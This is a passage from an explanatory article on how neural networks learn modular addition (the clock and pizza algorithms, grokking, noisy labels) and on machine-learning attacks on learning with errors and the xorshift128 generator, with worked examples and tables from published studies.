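1. A table of learned weights, the embedding, turns each residue into 128 numbers. These encode cos(wa) and sin(wa) for the first input, and cos(wb) and sin(wb) for the second.
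2. The attention heads, which carry information between positions, and a hidden layer of 512 ReLU units combine these values into waves of the sum:
 cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)
 sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)
3. For each candidate answer c, the output weights supply the constants cos(wc) and sin(wc), which gives
 cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc).
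4. The network adds up these values over all its frequencies.

The cosine in step 3 reaches its maximum of 1 when a + b − c is a multiple of 113, that is, when c is the correct answer.

Take p = 7, k = 1, a = 3 and b = 5. The cosine and sine are −0.901 and 0.434 for a, and −0.223 and −0.975 for b. Step 2 gives cos(w(a + b)) = 0.200 + 0.423 = 0.623 and sin(w(a + b)) ≈ 0.782, which is the position of the residue 1 on the circle. The logits are then:

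| c | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit | 0.623 | 1 | 0.623 | −0.223 | −0.901 | −0.901 | −0.223 |

The highest is at c = 1, and 3 + 5 = 8 is indeed 1 modulo 7.

One frequency is enough to get the right answer here, but with a larger prime the neighbouring answers score almost as high. For p = 113 and k = 1, the correct answer scores only 0.0015 higher than the next one. Using several frequencies separates them much better, because an answer that scores close to the correct one at one frequency usually scores much lower at another. Nanda and colleagues' network used the frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five had equal weight, the correct answer would score 5 and the best wrong answers, 16 steps away, would score about 2.6.

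### Waves in the weights and activations

The first evidence for this algorithm was the network's periodic structure. When Nanda and colleagues took Fourier transforms of the embedding, only six of the 56 frequencies were notably strong, and the later layers used five of them significantly. One attention head varied with frequency 35 and one hidden neuron with frequency 42. Training had started from random weights and nothing in the architecture favours waves, so this pattern is unlikely to be an accident. However, it doesn't show what the network does with the waves.

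The output weights provide more specific evidence. The algorithm needs one cosine and one sine per frequency, which makes ten patterns, and these ten patterns reproduce the map from hidden units to logits with an error below 0.55% of its size. Each pattern reads off one weighted sum of the hidden units, and the algorithm requires that sum to be a wave of a + b. At frequency 14, for example, the largest terms in one of these sums were

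44.6 cos(wa) cos(wb) − 43.6 sin(wa) sin(wb),

which is close to 44.1 cos(w(a + b)). Across the ten sums, the predicted wave explained between 93.2% and 98.2% of the variance. For individual neurons the fit was looser. Products of waves at a single frequency explained more than 85% of the variance in 433 of the 512 neurons.

Nanda and colleagues then replaced or removed parts of the network and measured the loss, which is low when the network gives the correct answer a high probability:

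| Change to the trained network | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Replace the 433 neurons with their fitted formulas | 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Keep only the waves of a + b in the fitted neurons | 5.5 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Replace the logits with a weighted sum of five cosines | 4.7 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Remove everything but the five frequencies from the logits | 7.2 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Keep only the ten predicted directions in the hidden layer | 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ |
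| Remove those ten directions | 5.27 |

Removing the ten directions raises the loss to 5.27, which is worse than the 4.73 from guessing uniformly among 113 answers. Several of the replacements lower the loss, which suggests that the parts the formulas leave out interfere slightly with the answer. These improvements are tiny in absolute terms because the original network already gave the correct answer almost all the probability. The rise to 5.27 is much stronger evidence, because it would not have happened if the network could compute the sum without these directions.

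### Progress before the jump in accuracy

Once they knew the five frequencies, Nanda and colleagues could use two measures to trace when the algorithm formed during training. The restricted loss is computed with only those frequencies kept in the logits, so it falls as the algorithm gets better at solving the task by itself. The excluded loss is computed on the training examples with the five frequencies removed. It rises if the network's correct answers on those examples have come to depend on these frequencies.

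During the first 1,400 passes through the data, the training loss and the excluded loss both fell, so the network was memorising without the waves. From about pass 1,400 to pass 9,400, the training and test losses stayed nearly flat, but the excluded loss rose and the restricted loss began to fall. The algorithm was forming during this period, well before test accuracy improved. Between passes 9,400 and 14,000, the weights shrank sharply and the test loss dropped. Nanda and colleagues attribute this last phase to weight decay, which removes the memorised answers once the more efficient algorithm can replace them. Their networks did not grok without weight decay or another form of regularisation.

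This resembles the hidden growth of the relevant weights in parity networks. But both measures depend on the frequencies found in the finished network, so no one could have computed them during training. Nanda and colleagues also say they have no general way to predict when the jump will happen.

### How hidden units multiply

Step 2 of the algorithm requires products such as cos(wa) cos(wb), but a hidden unit can only add its inputs and apply its activation function. The simplest solution uses units that square their input. Doshi, Das and colleagues (2023), in *To grok or not to grok*, give a full set of weights for such a network, following earlier work by Andrey Gromov. Each unit adds one wave of a and one wave of b, with the same frequency and random phases φ and ψ, and squares the result:

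(cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + ψ))².

Expanding the square produces the product 2 cos(wa + φ) cos(wb + ψ), which equals

cos(w(a + b) + φ + ψ) + cos(w(a − b) + φ − ψ).

The unit's output weight for answer c is cos(wc + φ + ψ). Multiplying the first of these terms by this weight gives ½ cos(w(a + b − c)), in which the phases cancel, plus a term that still contains them. Every other term in the expansion also contains some combination of φ and ψ. Over many units with random phases, the terms containing phases average out, leaving the cos(w(a + b − c)) term, which is the logit the algorithm needs.

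Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Probability-Signature Dynamics*, tested how much the shape of the activation function matters. Two-layer networks with squaring or ReLU units generalised well given suitable weight decay. Networks with linear units barely learned the training set, and those with tanh units generalised poorly. This agrees with their theory, in which learning depends on the squared term in the activation function's expansion around zero, a term tanh lacks. They treat ReLU separately because it has a kink at zero, so the expansion does not apply directly.

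Their theory also explains why training produces waves. While the weights are small, each frequency in a hidden unit develops almost independently. The unit has three coefficients at that frequency, for a, b and the answer, and each grows at a rate proportional to the product of the other two, minus a loss from weight decay. As in the idealised parity network, this growth starts slowly and then accelerates, so the frequency with the best random start soon dominates the unit. Units in which no frequency grows fast enough shrink to zero. In a test with p = 7 and 50 hidden units, about half the units developed a dominant frequency, and the simplified equations predicted the correct frequency in 93% of those units.

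*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) also tries to follow two-layer networks from the start of training to the final solution. Wang and colleagues credit it with explaining the competition between frequencies, but note that it assumes waves are the right description, whereas their own work derives the waves from the training data. *Intrinsic Task Symmetry Drives Generalization in Algorithmic Tasks* (2026) instead argues from the properties of addition. If a network has learned that order and grouping do not affect a sum, its embeddings should lie on a closed helix, a loop that can wind around several circles at once.

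### The clock and the pizza

Nanda and colleagues' algorithm is now often called the clock, because it adds angles the way a clock adds hours. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) argued in *The Clock and the Pizza* that very similar networks can use a different method. They trained two transformers on addition modulo 59, one with ordinary attention and one with attention fixed to weight the inputs equally. The second network could not use attention to multiply, and they concluded that it used an algorithm they named the pizza.

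The pizza algorithm also places a and b on a circle, but then takes the midpoint between them:

½(cos(wa) + cos(wb), sin(wa) + sin(wb)) = cos(w(a − b)/2) · (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2)).

All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on one line through the centre of the circle. To find the answer, the network has to determine which line the midpoint is on, like finding the slice of a pizza on which an olive lies. It can do this with absolute values, which ReLU units compute easily, because |cos t| − |sin t| is within 0.17 of cos(2t) for every t. This doubles the angle w(a + b)/2 to the required w(a + b), and the logit becomes approximately

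|cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c)).

The second factor is the clock's logit, and the first depends on how far apart the inputs are. With p = 7 and k = 1, the pairs (4, 4), (0, 1), (3, 5) and (2, 6) all sum to 1 modulo 7. The clock gives the correct answer a logit of 1 for all four pairs, while the pizza formula gives 1, 0.901, 0.623 and 0.223. Inputs on nearly opposite sides of the circle have a midpoint close to the centre, where the lines are hard to tell apart.

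Zhong and colleagues used this difference to tell the two algorithms apart. Their first measure, distance irrelevance, compares how much the correct answer's logit varies among input pairs with the same a − b to how much it varies over all pairs. It is near zero if a − b determines the logit, as in the pizza formula. The network with fixed attention scored 0.17, and the one with ordinary attention scored 0.85.

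The second measure, gradient symmetricity, checks whether a small change to the embedding of a affects a logit in the same way as the same change to the embedding of b. A midpoint depends only on the sum of the two embeddings, so the effects should be identical. The clock multiplies the embeddings, so the effect of changing one depends on the value of the other. The scores were 99.37% for fixed attention and 33.36% for ordinary attention.

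They also compared the formulas directly by cutting the fixed-attention network's embedding down to a single circle. The pizza formula then explained about 99.2% of the variance in the network's logits, and the clock formula about 75%. The network answered 32.8% of pairs correctly with one circle and 91.4% with three. More circles help because the network does poorly on pairs that lie opposite each other on a circle, and those pairs are closer together on another. The ordinary network reached 100% with three circles.

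Zhong and colleagues then varied the strength of attention between these two extremes and found a fairly sharp transition. Networks with weak attention mostly measured as pizzas, and networks with strong attention mostly measured as clocks. Wider networks needed stronger attention to become clocks. These results cover only the networks whose embeddings formed clear circles, which were 34.31% of the accurate one-layer transformers and about 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers. Some of the other embeddings were shaped like a line or a more complicated curve, and the team left those networks' algorithms for later work. The cut-off for a clear circle was strict, so some of the excluded networks may have used similar methods.

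### One algorithm behind both?

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* proposes that the clock, the pizza and several other solutions are versions of one algorithm, which resembles the Chinese remainder theorem. Under that theorem, if a modulus is a product of numbers with no common factors, the remainders for those numbers determine a residue. For example, 91 = 7 × 13, and 10 is the only residue modulo 91 that leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13. A network could use this to split one large addition into several small ones.

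A prime modulus cannot be split in this way, so the paper uses a looser version. A wave of frequency 11 modulo 66 repeats exactly every six residues, so it takes the same value on 0, 6, 12 and so on. This evenly spaced set is called a coset. Modulo 67, the same wave almost repeats every six residues, so it is high on a set of residues six apart and falls off gradually along the set, which the paper calls an approximate coset. With p = 7 and frequency 2, for example, the wave is positive on 3, 0 and 4, which are neighbours if we count round the circle in steps of four.

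Each frequency narrows the answer to a group of candidates. The groups differ between frequencies, but they all contain the correct answer. Adding the waves gives the highest total to the answer where they all peak, so the network does not need to compute the intersection of the groups explicitly.

The paper proves a bound on how many frequencies this takes. If a network adds m randomly chosen frequencies with equal weight, then with probability at least ρ the correct answer beats every other by more than δm, provided that

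m > (2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1),

where n is the modulus. For n = 113, δ = 0.1 and ρ = ½, four frequencies are enough, and multiplying the modulus by ten raises the number to six. The number of frequencies should therefore grow with the logarithm of the modulus. The researchers trained clock and pizza transformers and ordinary multilayer networks on prime and composite moduli over several orders of magnitude, and logarithmic curves fitted the number of learned frequencies well.

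This result is good evidence that the networks use few frequencies, but it does not favour the new account over the clock. The theorem's sum of cosines is the same as the one Nanda and colleagues found in the logits, so a clock with random frequencies would show the same growth. Networks with one hidden layer and no trainable embedding are an exception, because they learn all the available frequencies, about n/2. Adding an embedding or a second hidden layer sharply reduces the number, and the researchers say they do not know why.

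Under this account, a first-layer neuron's value before the ReLU is the sum of a wave in a and a wave in b, both at the same frequency. The researchers fitted this formula to neurons in networks of up to four layers. In networks without attention, replacing the neurons in every layer with sums of such waves left accuracy at 100%. In transformers, the formula worked well for the first layer, but later layers also needed waves in a + b. These sums are compatible with the products that Nanda and colleagues fitted, because they studied neurons after the ReLU, which can turn a sum of waves into products.

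The researchers first expected networks to use the exact theorem whenever the modulus had factors. Networks trained modulo 66 preferred frequencies that gave exact cosets, but they often learned only one of these, along with other frequencies that did not fit the factors. Neurons with either kind of frequency behaved alike, which led the researchers to the approximate version of the theorem.

### Comparing the two kinds of network again

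In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) went further and disputed that the clock occurs in practice. Most of them had also worked on the approximate Chinese remainder account, so this is not an independent check. They grouped first-layer neurons by frequency and studied the shape that each group's pre-ReLU values form as a and b run through all the residues.

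If a neuron's waves for a and b have the same phase, the group encodes only the sum of the two points on the circle. These sums fill a flat disc. The pizza uses this representation. If the phases are independent, the group keeps the two points separate, and the shape is a torus, like the surface of a doughnut. In the clock and pizza networks that Zhong and colleagues published, two dimensions explained more than 99% of the variance, so both had the disc. Networks that received the two embeddings side by side without adding them had the torus.

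Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues found the same pattern in hundreds of newly trained networks. They recorded the pair (a, b) that activated each neuron most strongly, and in both types of transformer these pairs clustered where a = b. The difference between the two distributions was small but statistically significant.

This shows that the hidden layers of the two networks start from very similar information. The networks still differ, because later weights can use the same disc differently, and Zhong and colleagues measured clear differences in the logits. Part of the disagreement is about what counts as the same algorithm. All these networks place residues on circles and add up waves that peak at the correct answer. They differ in how strongly the logits depend on the distance between the inputs, so a description that covers every version will not predict that dependence.

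The same question arises for other groups. A group is a set with an operation that can be undone, such as the residues under addition or the reorderings of a list. According to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, Chughtai and colleagues proposed a general version of the clock, in which networks represent each group element as a matrix and multiply the matrices. Stander and colleagues later examined networks trained under the same conditions to combine reorderings and found circuits based on cosets instead. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* conjectures that networks use exact or approximate cosets for every group, but its experiments cover only modular addition.

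### Training on wrong answers

A network can fit wrong training labels only by memorising them, because no simple rule produces them. Doshi and colleagues used this to test whether the rule and the memorised errors are stored in different neurons. They trained a two-layer network with 500 squaring units on half of all pairs modulo 97 and gave 35% of these training pairs, about 1,650, random labels. Without regularisation, the network fitted nearly all the training labels, including the wrong ones, and was still close to 100% accurate on unseen pairs.

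Doshi and colleagues measured how periodic each neuron's weights were to find out what role each neuron played. They took the Fourier coefficients of the weights and divided the sum of their fourth powers by the square of the sum of their squares. The result is 1 if only one coefficient is nonzero and 1/97 if all 97 have equal magnitude. The neurons fell into a high-scoring group and a low-scoring group.

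They then removed neurons one at a time. When they started with the least periodic, accuracy on the wrongly labelled examples fell while accuracy on unseen pairs stayed high. When they started with the most periodic, accuracy fell on both unseen pairs and correctly labelled training pairs, but the network continued to reproduce the wrong labels. The less periodic neurons had therefore mainly stored the errors rather than the whole training set. Removing neurons in both orders makes this a strong test, because a single order could not rule out that one group mattered more for everything.

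Regularisation changed the balance between the groups. With the same data, increasing the weight decay had these effects:

| Weight decay | Wrongly labelled training pairs | Unseen pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Network reproduces the wrong labels | Near 100% correct |
| 5 | Network reproduces some of them | Near 100% correct |
| 15 | Network gives the true sums instead | 100% correct |
| 20 | Network ends up guessing | Rises to 100%, then falls to chance |

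At a weight decay of 15, training accuracy was only about 65%, well below the accuracy on unseen pairs, and almost all the less periodic, memorising neurons had disappeared. Dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, had a similar effect. Batch normalisation, which rescales each neuron's output, left the memorising neurons in place but reduced their influence. In one-layer transformers and three-layer ReLU networks, only weight decay stopped the network from fitting any of the wrong labels.

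Wang and colleagues repeated the experiment with addition modulo 113 and 10% random labels. With a small weight decay, their network learned both the rule and the random labels. With five times as much, it learned the rule and ignored the random labels, which agrees with Doshi and colleagues' result for strong regularisation. Without weight decay, it memorised all the training data and got the unseen pairs wrong, whereas Doshi and colleagues' network had generalised without it. The two studies used different loss functions, activation functions and optimisers, so we cannot tell from this comparison which of these caused the difference.

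Wang and colleagues also explain why the loss on wrongly labelled examples at first falls faster than the loss on correct ones, which Liu and Lu had reported earlier in 2026. In a correct addition table, two pairs with the same first number never have the same answer. When random labels give two such pairs the same answer, learning one example also helps with the other. With 10% random labels and a full table of pairs, a wrongly labelled example has on average about two such partners and a correct one about 0.2, so early progress on an example doesn't show that its label is correct.

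### Parity as addition modulo 2

Modulo 2, the only non-constant wave is cos(πa), the sign of the bit, which is 1 when a = 0 and −1 when a = 1. The sines are all zero, so the clock's first formula reduces to cos(π(a + b)) = cos(πa) cos(πb), which means that the sign of the XOR of two bits is the product of their signs.

The pizza formula fails for addition modulo 2 (XOR) because 0 and 1 are opposite each other. The midpoint of two different bits is 0, so the logits for both answers are zero. Adding a constant fixes this. The midpoint of two equal bits is +1 or −1, so its absolute value is 1 when the XOR is 0 and 0 when the XOR is 1, and a threshold of ½ separates the two cases.

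Wang and colleagues also trained a network on longer bit strings, to output the XOR of two six-bit numbers. For any mask, the parity of a XOR b is the product of the parities of a and b, so each of the 63 nonzero masks can serve as a frequency. They predicted from the training data that each neuron would concentrate on one mask. As test accuracy rose, more neurons did so, with the same mask for both inputs and the output. This evidence comes from the pattern of the weights, as with the periodic embeddings in Nanda and colleagues' network. Removing individual masks would be a stronger test.

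These tasks are nevertheless much easier than finding a hidden parity. In addition modulo a prime, every nonzero frequency gives its highest value to the correct answer, so training can build on whichever frequencies start out strongest. In the six-bit XOR task, every mask is useful too, but one mask only narrows the 64 possible answers to 32, so a network needs at least six. For a hidden parity, only one mask is useful. This is why a network can learn addition from a few thousand examples with a third of the labels wrong, while the same level of noise makes a long hidden parity impractical to learn. Noisy modular equations with a secret have the same difficulty, because the network must find the unknown multipliers as well as learn to add.

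## Recovering a secret from noisy modular equations

*SALSA* (Wenger, Chen and colleagues, 2022) was the first paper to use transformers to attack learning with errors (LWE), the problem of finding a secret s from noisy equations b = a·s + e (mod q).

SALSA trains a transformer to predict b from a, a list of n residues, using examples that all share one secret. It writes numbers in base 81, so with q = 251 the residue 200 becomes the digits 2 and 38.

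When the secret could be any list of residues, the networks learned only problems with one or two coordinates, even without noise. Wenger and colleagues therefore turned to sparse binary secrets, which consist of zeros and a few ones. Some schemes for computing on encrypted data use such secrets for speed. SALSA recovered secrets with three ones for n up to 128, and with four ones for n below 70. These are small problems. An attacker could try all 341,376 ways to place three ones among 128 positions, whereas SALSA needed about five million examples with the same secret.

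The loss stayed flat for a long time, as it does with parities, then began to fall. SALSA often recovered the secret within one or two training rounds of the start of this fall, long before the network predicted accurately.

### Reading the secret from the outputs

The attacker treats the trained network as a black box and chooses inputs that isolate one coordinate of the secret. Take q = 17 and s = (1, 0, 1), and suppose the network is imperfect and always answers 2 too high:

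| Input | Correct value | Network's answer |
|---|---|---|
| (8, 0, 0) | 8 | 10 |
| (0, 8, 0) | 0 | 2 |
| (0, 0, 8) | 8 | 10 |
| (5, 11, 3) | 8 | 10 |
| (13, 11, 3), first coordinate raised by 8 | 16 | 1 |
| (5, 2, 3), second coordinate raised by 8 | 8 | 10 |
| (5, 11, 11), third coordinate raised by 8 | 16 | 1 |

The first three rows show direct recovery. A large answer suggests a 1 in the secret and an answer near zero suggests a 0, so the attacker reads off 1, 0, 1.

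The other rows show the distinguisher method, which changes one coordinate of an ordinary input and checks whether the prediction changes. Here, changing each coordinate in turn shifts the prediction by 8, 0 and 8 (from 10 to 1 is 8 steps modulo 17), which again gives 1, 0, 1. SALSA compared the new prediction with the true label. *SALSA PICANTE* (Li, Sotáková and colleagues, 2023) compared it with the network's prediction for the unchanged input, so a constant error like the one in the table cancels out.

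Direct recovery worked well for SALSA but failed as n grew, probably because inputs with a single nonzero coordinate look nothing like the training data. Li, Wenger and colleagues (2023), in *SALSA VERDE*, kept only the distinguisher. They took 128 held-out inputs from the same distribution as the training data, changed each coordinate in turn by between 0.3q and 0.7q, and added up the resulting changes in the model's output. They guessed that the secret had 1s at the coordinates with the largest totals.

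VERDE also recovers ternary secrets, whose entries are −1, 0 or 1. The distinguisher finds the nonzero entries, and a second test compares them in pairs. If two entries are equal, swapping the corresponding coordinates of the input **a** leaves the label unchanged. With s = (1, 0, −1), the input (5, 11, 3) gives 2, but swapping its outer coordinates gives −2, which is 15 modulo 17, so the two entries have opposite signs. That leaves two candidates, (1, 0, −1) and (−1, 0, 1).

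### Checking a candidate against the labels

To test a candidate secret, the attacker multiplies it with each a, subtracts the result from the label b and looks at the residues. This needs only the samples. The table does it for q = 17, with errors of −1, 0 or 1, and writes the residues from −8 to 8:

| a | b | Residue for (1, 0, 1) | Residue for (1, 1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (5, 11, 3) | 9 | 1 | −7 |
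| (14, 2, 9) | 6 | 0 | 7 |
| (7, 16, 12) | 1 | −1 | −5 |
| (1, 4, 13) | 14 | 0 | −8 |
| (16, 8, 6) | 6 | 1 | −1 |
| (3, 13, 0) | 2 | −1 | 3 |

The correct secret leaves only the errors as residues, while a wrong one also leaves a random multiple of at least one coordinate, which spreads the residues over the whole range. A given wrong candidate has about a 1 in 33,000 chance of producing six residues between −1 and 1. With SALSA's q = 251 and an error with standard deviation 3, the residues have a standard deviation of about 3 for the right secret and about 72.5 for a wrong one. For PICANTE, Li and colleagues found that 4n samples are enough to decide reliably at every n from 80 upwards.

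A candidate that passes the check is almost certainly correct, but a correct guess would pass too. The distinguisher provides a little more evidence about the network because it shows that the predictions depend on the right coordinates, though neither test shows how the network combines them.

### Why wrap-around makes learning hard

Without the modulus, finding the secret s would be a linear regression problem, which is easy to solve despite noise. The label would increase with each coordinate where s has a 1 and would not depend on the others. With the modulus and uniformly random coordinates, no single coordinate is correlated with the label once s has at least two ones. For any fixed value of one relevant coordinate, the remaining ones still make the sum uniform over the residues, so the average label stays the same. Hidden parities are hard to learn for the same reason.

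If the coordinates are small, the sum rarely passes the modulus and the signal returns. Wenger and colleagues tested this with n = 50 by limiting the coordinates to the lowest 40% of the range. The attack then recovered secrets with 15 ones, compared with four when the coordinates covered the full range.

In VERDE, Li and colleagues measured the effect directly by writing residues from −q/2 to q/2 and calculating the share of training examples in which the sum needed no reduction modulo q. In 210 runs with n = 256, the attack succeeded when this share exceeded about 67%. For uniform coordinates, the share is two thirds when the secret has three ones and 60% when it has four, which fits SALSA's difficulty with secrets that have more than three ones. The share depends on the secret and the data, not on the network's starting weights. This helps explain why, in an earlier PICANTE experiment,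 all 20 networks found one secret and none of 20 found another.

The threshold also gives a rough scaling law. If the coordinates have standard deviation σ, a sum of h of them has standard deviation σ√h. About 68% of a bell curve lies within one standard deviation of the mean, so the attack should work when σ√h is at most q/2. Uniform coordinates have σ = q/√12, which gives h ≤ 3. Multiplying σ by a factor α < 1 raises the limit to 3/α².

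### Shrinking the coordinates

Real attackers cannot choose small coordinates, but they can combine samples to produce them. Subtracting a sample with a = (7, 4, 12) from one with a = (8, 3, 13) gives (1, −1, 1). The new equation has the same secret, and its error is the difference of the two original errors. PICANTE does this on a large scale with BKZ, a standard lattice reduction algorithm that searches for combinations with small entries. At n = 350, it starts with 4n = 1,400 samples and reduces many different subsets of them to produce a training set of four million. VERDE made this step faster and more effective.

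| Attack | Secrets recovered in full | Largest n | Size of q at that n | Most nonzero entries at that n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SALSA | Binary | 128 | 2⁸ | 3 |
| PICANTE | Binary | 350 | 2³² | 60 |
| VERDE | Binary and ternary | 512 | 2⁴¹ | 63 binary, 60 ternary |

A larger q makes LWE easier to solve because lattice reduction can shrink the coordinates further. Schemes for computing on encrypted data with n = 1,024 use a q of around 2²⁷, much smaller than the values in the lower rows.

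At n = 512, seven days of reduction shrank the spread of the coordinates to 52% of its original value, and VERDE recovered secrets with up to 20 ones. After 35 days, the spread was down to 32%, and VERDE recovered secrets with up to 63 ones. The scaling law predicts maximums of only 11 and 29 ones.

*Improving ML Attacks on LWE with Data Repetition and Stepwise Regression* (Alfarano, Saxena and colleagues, 2026) describes an unevenness in BKZ's reduction that helps to explain the gap. BKZ leaves the first few coordinates, the "cruel" region, almost uniform and makes the rest, the "cool" region, small. A secret with many ones can therefore be easy to recover if few of them fall in the cruel region. Earlier networks succeeded only with up to three ones there, which was also SALSA's limit. As late as October 2025, *TAPAS*, a collection of LWE datasets, used secrets with three or four cruel ones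 for its baseline tests because existing attacks could recover them.

### Changing the loss and the data

Researchers have also tried to make modular addition itself easier to learn. *Salsa Fresca* (2024) replaces the digits with an angular embedding that places the residues on a circle from the start, an arrangement that networks trained on modular addition learn on their own. The network also outputs a point, and the loss is the distance between that point and the label's point on the circle. With this design, the attack reached n = 1,024 for q around 2⁵⁰.

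Until the network can predict the label, the circular loss pulls its output towards the centre of the circle, because a point at distance r from the centre has an average squared distance of 1 + r² from the target. At the centre, the loss is the same for every label, so the network learns little. *Making Hard Problems Easier with Custom Data Distributions and Loss Regularization* (2024) adds a penalty proportional to r² + 1/r², which is smallest on the circle. It also mixes in sparser examples, which have fewer nonzero terms to add. Together these changes let networks learn noiseless sums of many terms. An attacker can use the penalty, but has to work with whatever samples the cipher produces.

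*Learning Large-Scale Modular Addition with an Auxiliary Modulus* (2026) reports a further gain for noiseless sums. With 100,000 training examples, its method added eight numbers modulo 31 with 89.1% accuracy, while the baseline with the same token embedding failed to learn. Adding every term is still easier than LWE, where the network must also learn which terms count.

Alfarano and colleagues got their gains mainly by using more data and repeating examples during training. With n = 64 and no lattice reduction, they recovered noisy secrets with six ones from 50 million examples, each used 20 times. So three ones was not a hard limit, but the network processed up to a billion examples, counting repeats, to find one of only 75 million possible secrets.

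Repeating examples did more than reduce the need for fresh data. For one secret with 70 ones at n = 256, doubling the total amount of training cut the number of guesses needed by a factor of about 1.6 when every example was new, and by about 3.9 when each appeared 50 times. Larger networks did not help.

### The latest results and the classical attacks

With these changes, Alfarano and colleagues recovered binary secrets with up to eight cruel ones. They compare the largest number of ones recovered with earlier networks and with Cool and Cruel, an attack without a network that tries every arrangement of the cruel ones:

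| n and size of q | Alfarano and colleagues | Earlier networks | Cool and Cruel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256, 2¹² | 14 | 8 | 12 |
| 256, 2²⁰ | 70 | 33 | not given |
| 512, 2²⁸ | 12 | not given | 12 |
| 512, 2⁴¹ | 75 | 63 | 60 |

The record of 75 came from synthetic data that imitate BKZ output. An attacker could not label these data without knowing the secret. With genuinely reduced samples, the maximum was 70, but there were far fewer of them in that setting. In the other three settings, genuinely reduced samples matched the best result.

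The network also contributes less to recovering the largest secrets than their size suggests. At n = 256 and q around 2²⁰, the cruel region has 34 coordinates, and there are about 18 million ways to place eight ones in it. The network ranks these coordinates, and the attack derives 15,000 guesses from the ranking after each round of training. For each guess, the attack uses stepwise regression to find the other 62 of the secret's 70 ones, which are in the cool region. This method repeatedly fits a linear model and discards the coordinate with the smallest effect. The residue check then picks out the correct secret. Alfarano and colleagues estimate that this recovers 38% of random secrets with 70 ones, since many have more than eight in the cruel region.

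Comparisons with classical lattice attacks are less clear. For n = 256 and a secret with 31 ones, PICANTE took 70 hours. Its developers also ran the uSVP attack, which looks for the secret as the shortest vector in a specially built lattice, and it took 230 to 240 hours on the same machines. But PICANTE's preprocessing ran in parallel on thousands of processors and used about 430,000 processor-hours. Li and colleagues likewise say that VERDE is faster than uSVP but uses more computing resources.

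uSVP is also not the obvious rival for sparse secrets. *Benchmarking Attacks on Learning with Errors* (2024) notes that some variants of another approach, the dual attack, work especially well on them, including hybrids that combine lattice reduction with guessing. For PICANTE's setting at n = 350, the standard estimation software puts the cost of the best classical attack at about 2⁴² operations, whereas designers aim for at least 2¹²⁸. The evidence shows that networks can solve LWE problems far beyond exhaustive search, but it does not establish that they beat the best classical methods. None of these attacks breaks the standardised schemes, whose secrets are not sparse.

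### A partial look inside

PICANTE does include one method that uses the network's internals. Its transformer has an encoder that reads a and a decoder that produces b, and the cross-attention scores between them measure how strongly the decoder draws on each coordinate of a. Li and colleagues added up these scores over 10,000 inputs and guessed that the secret had a 1 at the highest-scoring coordinates. This method was the first to succeed, alone or tied, for 10 of the 16 secrets that PICANTE recovered at n = 256, and for two of eight at n = 350. VERDE dropped it because the distinguisher worked better on its data and because encoder-only networks have no cross-attention scores.

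The scores identify the relevant coordinates but not how the network combines them. It could add angles, which would handle wrap-around automatically, or it could add the coordinates as ordinary numbers and be right only when the sum stays within range. The 67% threshold fits the second method better, but it comes from counting successful attacks. A more direct test would compare the network's errors on inputs whose sums do and do not wrap around. Removing individual frequencies from its activations would show whether it relies on angles.

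## Networks that predict pseudo-random number generators

A pseudo-random number generator starts from a value called the seed, keeps an internal state and computes each output from that state. The calculation has none of the random errors that make Gaussian elimination fail on LWE. How hard the generator is for a network to predict depends on how many bits of the state affect each output bit and whether earlier outputs reveal those bits.

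### Small parities in xorshift128

The generator xorshift128 has a state of four 32-bit numbers, x, y, z and w. They are simply its last four outputs, with x the oldest. It computes the next output o in two steps:

t = x XOR (x << 11)

o = w XOR (w >> 19) XOR t XOR (t >> 8)

The symbols << and >> shift all the bits left or right by the given number of places, dropping bits at one end and adding zeros at the other. Shifting only moves bits around, so every output bit is the XOR of a few bits of x and w, between three and six of them. Counting from the lowest bit as bit 0, the lowest output bit is

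o₀ = x₀ XOR x₈ XOR w₀ XOR w₁₉.

Hassan (2021), in *Cracking Random Number Generators using Machine Learning*, trained a network on this generator for the security company NCC Group. The network had 128 inputs, one for each bit of the last four outputs, a hidden layer of 1,024 ReLU units, and 32 output units for the bits of the next number. After training on about two million numbers, it predicted every bit correctly on the training data, on 10,000 test numbers, and on 100,000 numbers from a new seed. Every seed except zero starts the generator at a different point on one cycle of 2¹²⁸ − 1 states, so the new seed produced unfamiliar inputs that follow the same rule.

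Hassan was improving on an earlier network that had 36 times as many weights and predicted more than 95% of the bits correctly. That network got the whole 32-bit number right only 26% of the time, because its errors were spread over 14 bits.

Each output bit is a sparse parity, which gradient descent can find if there are not too many candidate masks. About 5.4 billion masks have six ones among 128 positions. The network has 165,000 weights and sees two million examples in one pass. The product of these two numbers is about 3 × 10¹¹, which is larger than the number of masks, so the statistical query bound does not rule out success.

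### Tracing one output bit

To see what the network had learned, Hassan plotted the weights from the inputs to the hidden units. All the weights from y and z were small, as expected, since the formula does not use y or z. He then traced output bit 0 back to the inputs. Only five hidden units had large weights to that output, two positive and three negative, and those five units had large weights from only four inputs, numbered 0, 8, 96 and 115. The first 32 inputs hold x and the last 32 hold w, so these four are x₀, x₈, w₀ and w₁₉, the bits that the formula uses to compute output bit 0.

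The accuracy on new numbers is good evidence that the whole network computes this XOR. Each of the 16 settings of the four bits occurs about 6,000 times among 100,000 numbers, and the network got them all right. From his trace, Hassan also claimed where the calculation happens, but he did not test this. He expected the five units to act as an XOR. Their weights would fit a zigzag function, whose output weights alternate in sign, but he did not check the point at which each unit switches on.

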